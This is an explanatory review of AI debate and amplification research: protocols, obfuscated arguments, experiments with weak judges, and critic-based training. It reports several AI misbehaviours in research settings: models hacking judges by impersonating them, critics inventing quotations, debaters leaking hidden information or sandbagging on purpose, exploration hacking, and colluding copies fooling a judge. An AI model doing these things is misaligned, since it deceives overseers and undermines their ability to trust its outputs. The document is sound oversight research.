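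This may be a serious restriction. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people is likely to come less from raw computation than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. If that is right, the theory deals with computation, which is the less important advantage.

Debate also has difficulty with evidence that has to be weighed. It normally follows one line of argument, but a conclusion may depend on twenty weak pieces of evidence taken together. One debater can summarise them and let the other attack any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues note that this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

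### When nobody can find the flaw

If the argument is too large to write out in full, the debaters write out only the disputed part, as they do when counting primes. The challenger then has to know which part to dispute. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often keep the challenger from knowing this by using what they called an obfuscated argument, where both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

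A dishonest defender might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factors. The challenger knows that at least one assertion is false but has to guess which. The defender then divides the chosen range in the same way, and the challenger guesses again, until they reach a single number. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the judge will rule for the defender.

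Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions in their debates, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Many of these looked like honest arguments, which can also be long and depend on every step being right. A judge who learned to distrust every such argument would reject many correct ones.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. The argument must be either small enough for the debaters to go through all of it or robust enough to be wrong only if many of its parts are wrong. Theorists have since developed protocols for both cases.

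### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which an honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires and wins more often than not, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The defender has to write everything down, so the challenger can find any flaw.

They also replaced the perfectly reliable judge with one more like a person. In their model, human judgement is an oracle, a source that anyone can consult without seeing how it works, and it may give different answers to the same question. The defender therefore states a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no.

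Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The defender excludes one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If the challenger objects, the judge asks many raters whether the study is flawed. The defender wins if close to 75% of them say it is, and otherwise loses. The raters don't have to read the other studies.

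If a dishonest defender controlled the chance events, it could also cheat by choosing outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a very unlikely conclusion. To prevent this, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the numbers and keeps the fractional part. The result is random as long as at least one debater is honest.

The number of human judgements depends on a constant K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to human opinion. If K is 1, shifting every human answer by one percentage point can shift the final answer by at most one point. The protocol sets d to 150K and asks for

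192 × d² × log(100)

judgements on the disputed step. This number does not grow with the length of the computation, which is the main result. But with K equal to 1 and a natural logarithm, it is about 20 million.

The constants suit a proof more than a real project, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different ones. But much of the judge's work is hard to avoid. The test has to detect whether the defender's probability is off by one part in 600, and even an opinion poll would need about 350,000 answers for that precision. The work also grows with the square of K. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the length of the computation, and debate no longer saves the judge any work.

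If 70% of raters would wrongly accept the payment function, though, asking a million of them would still give the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is simply wrong about some questions.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes how a debater can exploit the tolerance for small inaccuracies by shifting its stated probabilities too little to lose, but enough to pass on information on a question the judge never asked. The amount of information can grow with the number of rounds. A debater could similarly choose among true statements to influence the judge's view of another matter. The proposed remedy is to look for consistent shifts over several rounds, which gives the verifier more work.

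Having to write everything out is a major drawback. For the billing change, the defender would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The protocol also keeps running after training, without human judges, and users trust an answer only if the challenger does not object. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debate could stop once training ended.

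### Putting probabilities on the pieces

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that are too large to write out. Its challenger, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

The defender, called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the direction of an error, and more points for larger errors.

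This removes most of the benefit of obfuscation. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover could gain more only if it knew where the flaw was, but then the argument would no longer be obfuscated.

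The guarantee holds only if the prover can answer every subclaim it introduces and there are few subclaims at each level. The amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The estimator is guaranteed to do well only on average over many questions, and its winning strategy can depend on the prover's.

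The most restrictive condition is stability. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the definition.

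An honest prover can lose if every way of dividing up its correct argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one, and rejecting both is safer. A prover defending correct code would therefore need overlapping evidence, such as many tests, so that its case doesn't depend on any one test. But twenty tests that each send a single payment don't show whether the code can handle two payments at once, so someone still has to judge whether the tests, taken together, would justify the conclusion.

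Training may also be difficult because an honest prover's advantage can be very small. The theorem guarantees the honest prover an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is the stability and d is the number of levels. With a stability of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, while the final round alone is worth up to one point.

### How much depends on each piece of evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. If the challenger shows that the defender's conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, the defender loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

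Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the defender counted don't support it, so checking one of them at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. But if the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper would reverse the conclusion, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it.

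If the debate has d levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows this bound for three levels in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims, which makes 970,299 claims at the bottom.

| Evidence at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, all 99 support | about 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| Majority needed, two-thirds support | about 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
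| Majority needed, 50 support | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 needed, all 99 support | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

Each run ends with one human judgement, so the second row needs 191 judgements. In the last row, checking every claim at the bottom would take less work than debating. Mathematical proofs and computer programs are often like this, because one bad step can ruin them. Debate is better suited to conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence.

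The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. The challenger also needs to know only how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, not which subclaims are false.

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as an oracle, which can be questioned but not inspected. Any such protocol needs roughly ρᵈ questions. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human judgements to one, but only if the debaters work through the whole tree, which has 970,299 claims in this example. Human effort and computing power can replace each other here, but an argument that depends on every detail needs a lot of one or the other.

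A second debater may be unnecessary when an argument is robust, meaning that a few wrong human answers would not change the result. For these cases, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols in which one model proves its answer to a verifier. No such protocol works for every computation that relies on human judgement, which is one reason to have a second debater. In the experiments of *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a single-prover protocol took less work for the verifier than doing the computation directly, but only for the largest circuits, and the prover did about 60 times as much work as the computation required. Those circuits computed a majority vote, which the verifier could have estimated by sampling, without the prover's help.

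### Can models learn to win honestly?

All these theorems show that a good strategy exists, but training still has to find it. Irving and colleagues described one way training might fail. Both debaters could become honest and, with no lies left to practice on, lose the ability to expose them. If one debater then started lying again, it would beat the other.

Lechner and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides. The debaters see a series of questions, and after each debate they learn only the verdict, never the true answer.

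In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in each round. The defender chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever the challenger says, while the weak one leads the judge to agree with the challenger. If the challenger always endorses the defender's answer, a defender that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument wins every round and never learns. The defender starts this way a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds.

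A challenger that tries to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because a perfect defender would beat it every time anyway. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring the challenger by regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. It then objects to every answer, and the expected total falls to at most 1.5 mistakes. In practice, a challenger trained on its average win rate would probably soon start objecting too, so the example is mostly a warning about how to set the reward.

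Their result about unreliable judges is more worrying. They define a debate learning dimension, d, as the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters with a fixed strategy can guarantee when the judge is always right. For some problems, k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k × d. If d is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, 100 wrong labels would add only about 100 mistakes plus some smaller terms. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts scattered at random might do less harm, but the result suggests that a judge who is usually right may not be good enough for training.

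Competition between debaters can slow learning. Lechner and colleagues constructed a problem on which competing debaters can be wrong half the time even when both minimise regret, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But cooperation requires both models to aim for the right answer, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but worried that, without an independent way to recognise honesty, the two could agree on the same lie.

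## Does debate help when the debaters are stronger than the judge?

Debate often helps a weaker judge, but under narrower conditions than the theory might suggest. It has clearly helped judges who could not see the evidence. Judges who can see everything the debaters see benefit less consistently. They need a critic that recognises wrong answers better than they do, and they need to check its critiques. When Google DeepMind trained a model through debate in 2026, a weak judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one, but the researchers had to keep the critiques short.

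### Judges who could not see the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who argued about science-fiction stories. The judge had not read the story and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Each debater defended one answer and could reveal short quotations from the text. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time.

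The judges' mistakes suggested that debate would improve as debaters became more skilled. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which would happen less often with a more skilled debater. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, and more skill would make a consultant better at this. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

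A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with stronger models. It used the same kind of story, with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. These results are some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

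However, the judges' only disadvantage in these experiments was that they couldn't see the text. A debater could make up for this by quoting the right passage, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Engels and colleagues' debate game also hid the text from the judge. The engineer reviewing the billing change can already open every file, so quotations alone would not help much.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in which no information was hidden from the judge, including maths, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The judge answering alone was a harder baseline to beat. Debate beat it when the judge could not see the text. On the other tasks, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all.

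Consultancy is a weak baseline if the consultant has to lie half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer. The judge found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When one side in a debate could choose its answer, the judge was slightly less likely than in consultancy to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. That tradeoff would be good in training, where a model is rewarded for every wrong answer the judge accepts.

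### A better critic and a judge who checks

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their debates, a model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The same model, acting as a critic, then says whether it agrees with the solution and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In consultancy, the first model defends its own solution and there is no critic. The model never has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, so this consultancy is a fairer baseline than the one in most earlier experiments.

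They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions. Plain accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge who approves everything. In one consultancy test, a judge that always agreed with the consultant would have scored 60.8% on accuracy but 37.8% on macro-F1.

The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, how many points debate added to the judge's score, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

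| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% | 98% |
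| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges. The capability gap alone does not explain which ones, since debate produced a clear gain on code at a gap of 8.5 points in solving ability but none at 13.2 points.

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without the debate. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but in the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at checking than the judge.

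The other condition is that the judge must verify the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions much less often after seeing a critic's argument, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either is enough by itself. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

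Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. Almost all of this improvement came from the critic's opening statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate.

A single critique takes little compute, but it lacks the repeated exchanges that the protocols in the last section use to narrow an enormous argument to one step. The judges here could read the whole solution, so there was little to narrow. The result doesn't show that later rounds would be useless for a 12,000-line code change.

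### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added competition maths and reported that debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and task. A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because the metric rewards judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure on which a random judge scores zero, and the five gains remained. The gains in plain accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

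In four of the five combinations, the judge also scored higher after a debate than when it read the solution with no further argument, by 5 to 19 points. The exception was the gpt-oss judge on maths, which scored 75.0% with the solution alone, 74.6% after a full debate and 68.2% after consultancy, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy did.

The judges also relied heavily on the critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it got right) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on hard problems, where judges would do badly anyway, so the drop doesn't prove that the critics misled them. But Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judges were mostly accepting what the critic said without checking it, even though the prompt told them to verify the solution.

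This would be fairly harmless if critics always reported what they believed. These critics could agree or disagree, and had not been rewarded in training for winning. But in the form of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, training rewards the critic for persuading the judge.

### Training with a critic

The first attempts to train debaters had mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), earlier work had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. That paper reported an improvement, but on questions about stories, where debaters were assigned the answers they defended.

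*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to how a company might use debate. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout training. The model started out slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it.

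The same model wrote a solution as the solver and a short critique as the critic. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the true answers.

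| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstated its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

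The more important difference came after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy declined while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its highest level. When a task has no answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and would not know when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer.

### A judge that stayed reliable

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

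MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A judge that accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If the solver then learns to make wrong answers more convincing, and the judge accepts 80 of them while still accepting 90 of the right ones, the MCC falls to 0.14.

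Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

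With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts. Some of the delay may reflect slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. Matches between earlier and later versions suggested that both players had stopped improving by then. The matches also showed no sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which a critic with no lies left to expose loses the ability to expose them.

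The critic made more difference when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Hacking then happened faster, but a critic slowed it, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, the solver came close to the accuracy it had reached under the normal judge. The reply did not help with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals.

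The researchers also tried telling the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it soon learned to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to win. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, because an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal that a model has learned.

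### Why critiques had a word limit

Critiques in the main experiments were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post about the experiment that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Khan and colleagues had already limited argument length in 2024 to counter the same bias.

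The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the solver has to prepare for every possible objection. Even with a limit, the critic used bold text and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did so because it got more reward by objecting. Under the weakened judge, it routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

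Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a lawyer who must argue a case whatever the facts. They plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training, so a dishonest critic never reaches users. This is reasonable as long as the judge still favors right solutions over wrong ones. But their approach needs only the solver to learn honesty, whereas in Irving and colleagues' proposal both sides are supposed to learn it.

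A word limit can keep the critic from explaining a complicated flaw. The objection about the payment lock and the three servers would fit easily into 150 words, but a flaw that depends on how five parts of a program interact might not. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players in some way. They would like to find a restriction that interferes less with good explanations.

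Better critics may not be enough either. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic with the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or they may have changed too rarely in response to its arguments.

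### When the critic hacks the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which debate made judge hacking worse. The solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge now accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so it still accepts correct solutions three times as often. Reinforcement learning typically compares a model's attempts with one another, so it can still favour the correct ones. The training signal is weaker and noisier, though, and it would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

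Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. The model in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B, could already solve nearly all the problems and recognise correct solutions. Its trainers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Because the critic had little left to learn about maths, persuasion may have been its easiest way to win more often.

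That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since the Google DeepMind critic also hacked its judge when it had no length limit, on problems that were still hard for the model. The 150-word limit may therefore explain much of the difference. No one has published a run that changes only the limit or only the problem difficulty.

### Does the critic need training at all?

If a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of this trouble. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without retraining any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every solution-critique pair. From these scores, the researchers could calculate what would happen if, for instance, the solver chose its most convincing solution out of ten and the critic chose its most damaging critique.

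On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best made the solver less accurate, which is a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of task, so most of the benefit came from having a critic rather than from competition between the two players.

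Kenton and colleagues found nearly the opposite. A solver trained against a critic that did not learn did no better than one trained with no critic, and they concluded that training both together was essential. The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of ten solutions is mild pressure compared with a long training run, in which a solver can learn tricks that work on many questions and gradually find what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment also notes that a stronger critic might matter only once the solver has begun to exploit an ordinary one. Arcadia Alignment's experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed small effects.

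### Does hacking depend on the judge or on the gap?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If the cause is the gap in ability between them, developers must upgrade the judge whenever they upgrade the model. If the judge's ability matters more, a good enough judge might remain adequate for several generations of models. The experiment with the weakened judge cannot show which explanation is right, because weakening the judge also widened the gap.

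Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two. Two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve school maths problems for rewards from a range of judges, without a critic. Wang measured how thoroughly each model fooled its judge with

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepted later. For example, one judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and about 86% later, so h was 0.81.

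Within the same model family, larger judges were much harder to fool. Late in training, h averaged about 0.97 for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, between 0.65 and 0.82 for one with 3 billion, and around 0.4 for one with 7 billion. Across all 12 combinations, models were less successful at fooling judges that had started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

One comparison goes against the idea that the gap matters most. The smaller model with the 3-billion judge had a wider gap in the judge's favour than the larger model with the 7-billion judge. If the wider gap protected the judge, hacking should have taken longer, but the 3-billion judge reached an h of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

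The evidence favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang says that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, and the exception could solve the problems about as well as the model it judged. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly outmatched. Size was also an unreliable guide across model families. For three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. A developer would do better to test how easily a model can fool a particular judge than to rely on the size of either.

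### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, that playing it well means giving correct answers most of the time, that this stays true once the agent is in use, and that the few remaining errors cannot together cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

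A plateau in training is only weak evidence that an agent is playing as well as it can. The agent might be exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a guarantee that the agent is not passing up large rewards, but they do not know how to get one. Kenton and colleagues did not try to provide one in their experiment.

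Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained debaters that had been instructed to do badly on health questions only. The debaters recovered well on other topics but much more slowly on health, especially in longer debates. They did not underperform subtly, and judges often penalised them. They recovered slowly because health made up only about 14% of the training questions and what they learned from the other questions no longer carried over to it. When half the questions were about health, they recovered at the same rate on health as on other topics. But a developer who did not know which topic was affected would not know which questions to add. In Kenton and colleagues' test, by contrast, the instruction to answer wrongly applied to every problem, so training could correct it everywhere.

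The safety case relies on a proof about the debate protocol to link good play to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, which is very different from a short critique of a maths solution. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full test of a prover-estimator game with reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. The proof also assumes stability and judgements that are not consistently wrong in one direction. People may not meet that standard, since human judges in a 2026 comparison were right less than 60% of the time even after a debate.

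The safety case also requires debate to continue after training. Every answer and action would go through a debate, and the company would keep retraining the agent on the results. Google DeepMind's plan to keep only the solver's first answer would remove this protection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also point out that debate works only if both sides are trying to win. Two copies of an already misaligned agent could agree to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to prevent this by starting with a model that is not yet misaligned enough to collude, but a safety case would have to demonstrate that the model meets this condition.

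Even then, some errors would remain, and Buhl and colleagues assume that these could all be parts of one plan. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, the company must show that ten bad actions are too few to do serious harm, even when coordinated. Buhl and colleagues would therefore run the agent in a data centre with no outside connection, let it return only a research paper, and reset everything after about 12 hours. The argument would not cover an agent like the one in the billing example, which could destroy a company's payment records with a single command.

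## How does amplification build a stronger overseer?

In amplification, a person splits a hard question among copies of the current model, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly, a step called distillation. The overseer improves along with the model, because each new model becomes part of the overseer.

Amplification works only if hard questions can be split into parts that the copies can answer separately, and if errors don't build up from one level to the next. Researchers have tested it much less than debate, and the only full tests of the original method used toy problems.

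### One round of training

In the algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, the person is H and the model is X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to X one after another, and combines the replies into an answer. The developers record every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies.
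3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the answers from step 3 directly, without subquestions.

X's replies are useless at first, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned to answer those, H can split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X then learns to answer these harder questions too.

The method resembles the training of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to find a better one than it would have chosen without searching, then learns to pick that move immediately. Unlike chess, where the rules determine who won, amplification has no outside measure of success. The way H splits questions and combines replies alone determines what counts as a good answer, so X learns any mistake that H makes consistently.

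### A tree of people

If every round of training worked perfectly, the model would first learn to answer as a person would alone. It would then learn to answer as a person would with help from several such assistants, and next as a person would if those assistants had assistants of their own. The ideal end point is a huge tree of people consulting people, which researchers call HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

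The tree is attractive because people make every judgement in it. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, someone has to decide how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such values as it learns to do the analysis. If it does, it could become far more capable than any one person and still reflect what people want.

It is unclear how capable such a tree would be. If each person in it works for only ten minutes, nobody spends years learning a subject, so people would have to record expertise in notes and pass it on in pieces. A false but persuasive claim could also travel up from the bottom by convincing each person who receives it. If the tree consists of copies of one person, they all have the same blind spots.

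The trained model doesn't have to work like the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own, often quicker, ways to reach the same answers, but nobody can then check its answer by reading through the subquestions.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five toy problems, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model had to work out where an item would end up after a rule for rearranging 64 items was applied up to 63 times. To find an item's position after 40 rearrangements, the program asked the model where the item would be after 20, and then where an item in that position would be after another 20. In another problem, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network.

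The researchers compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at most a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce each training answer as well as learn from it.

Amplification needed far less outside guidance than ordinary training. The program made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If each took a minute, a person would need 400 hours to make 24,000 decisions and more than 80 working years to give ten million answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more decisions than these problems did, but fewer than the number of examples needed to learn the whole task.

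The experiments showed that training can be stable even though the model learns from answers it helped to produce. They did not test whether people can split real questions, because the researchers chose problems with a known way to split them.

### What the tree costs

If each question splits into b subquestions and the splitting continues for L levels, the number of questions in the tree is

1 + b + b² + … + bᴸ = (bᴸ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

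Splitting each question into four subquestions produces 1,365 questions after five levels and about 1.4 million after ten, so running the whole tree for every question soon becomes impractical.

Distillation avoids this because each round of training runs only one level of the tree. Each training example takes four answers from the current model and a fifth that combines them, however many levels the model has already learned. If each round uses 10,000 examples, it takes 50,000 answers, so five levels take 250,000 and ten take 500,000. Running the full tree for 10,000 questions would take about 14 million answers at five levels and 14 billion at ten.

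### How small errors add up

Suppose each answer in the tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the final answer is right only if every other answer is. With five levels and 1,365 answers, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹³⁶⁵, or about one in a million.

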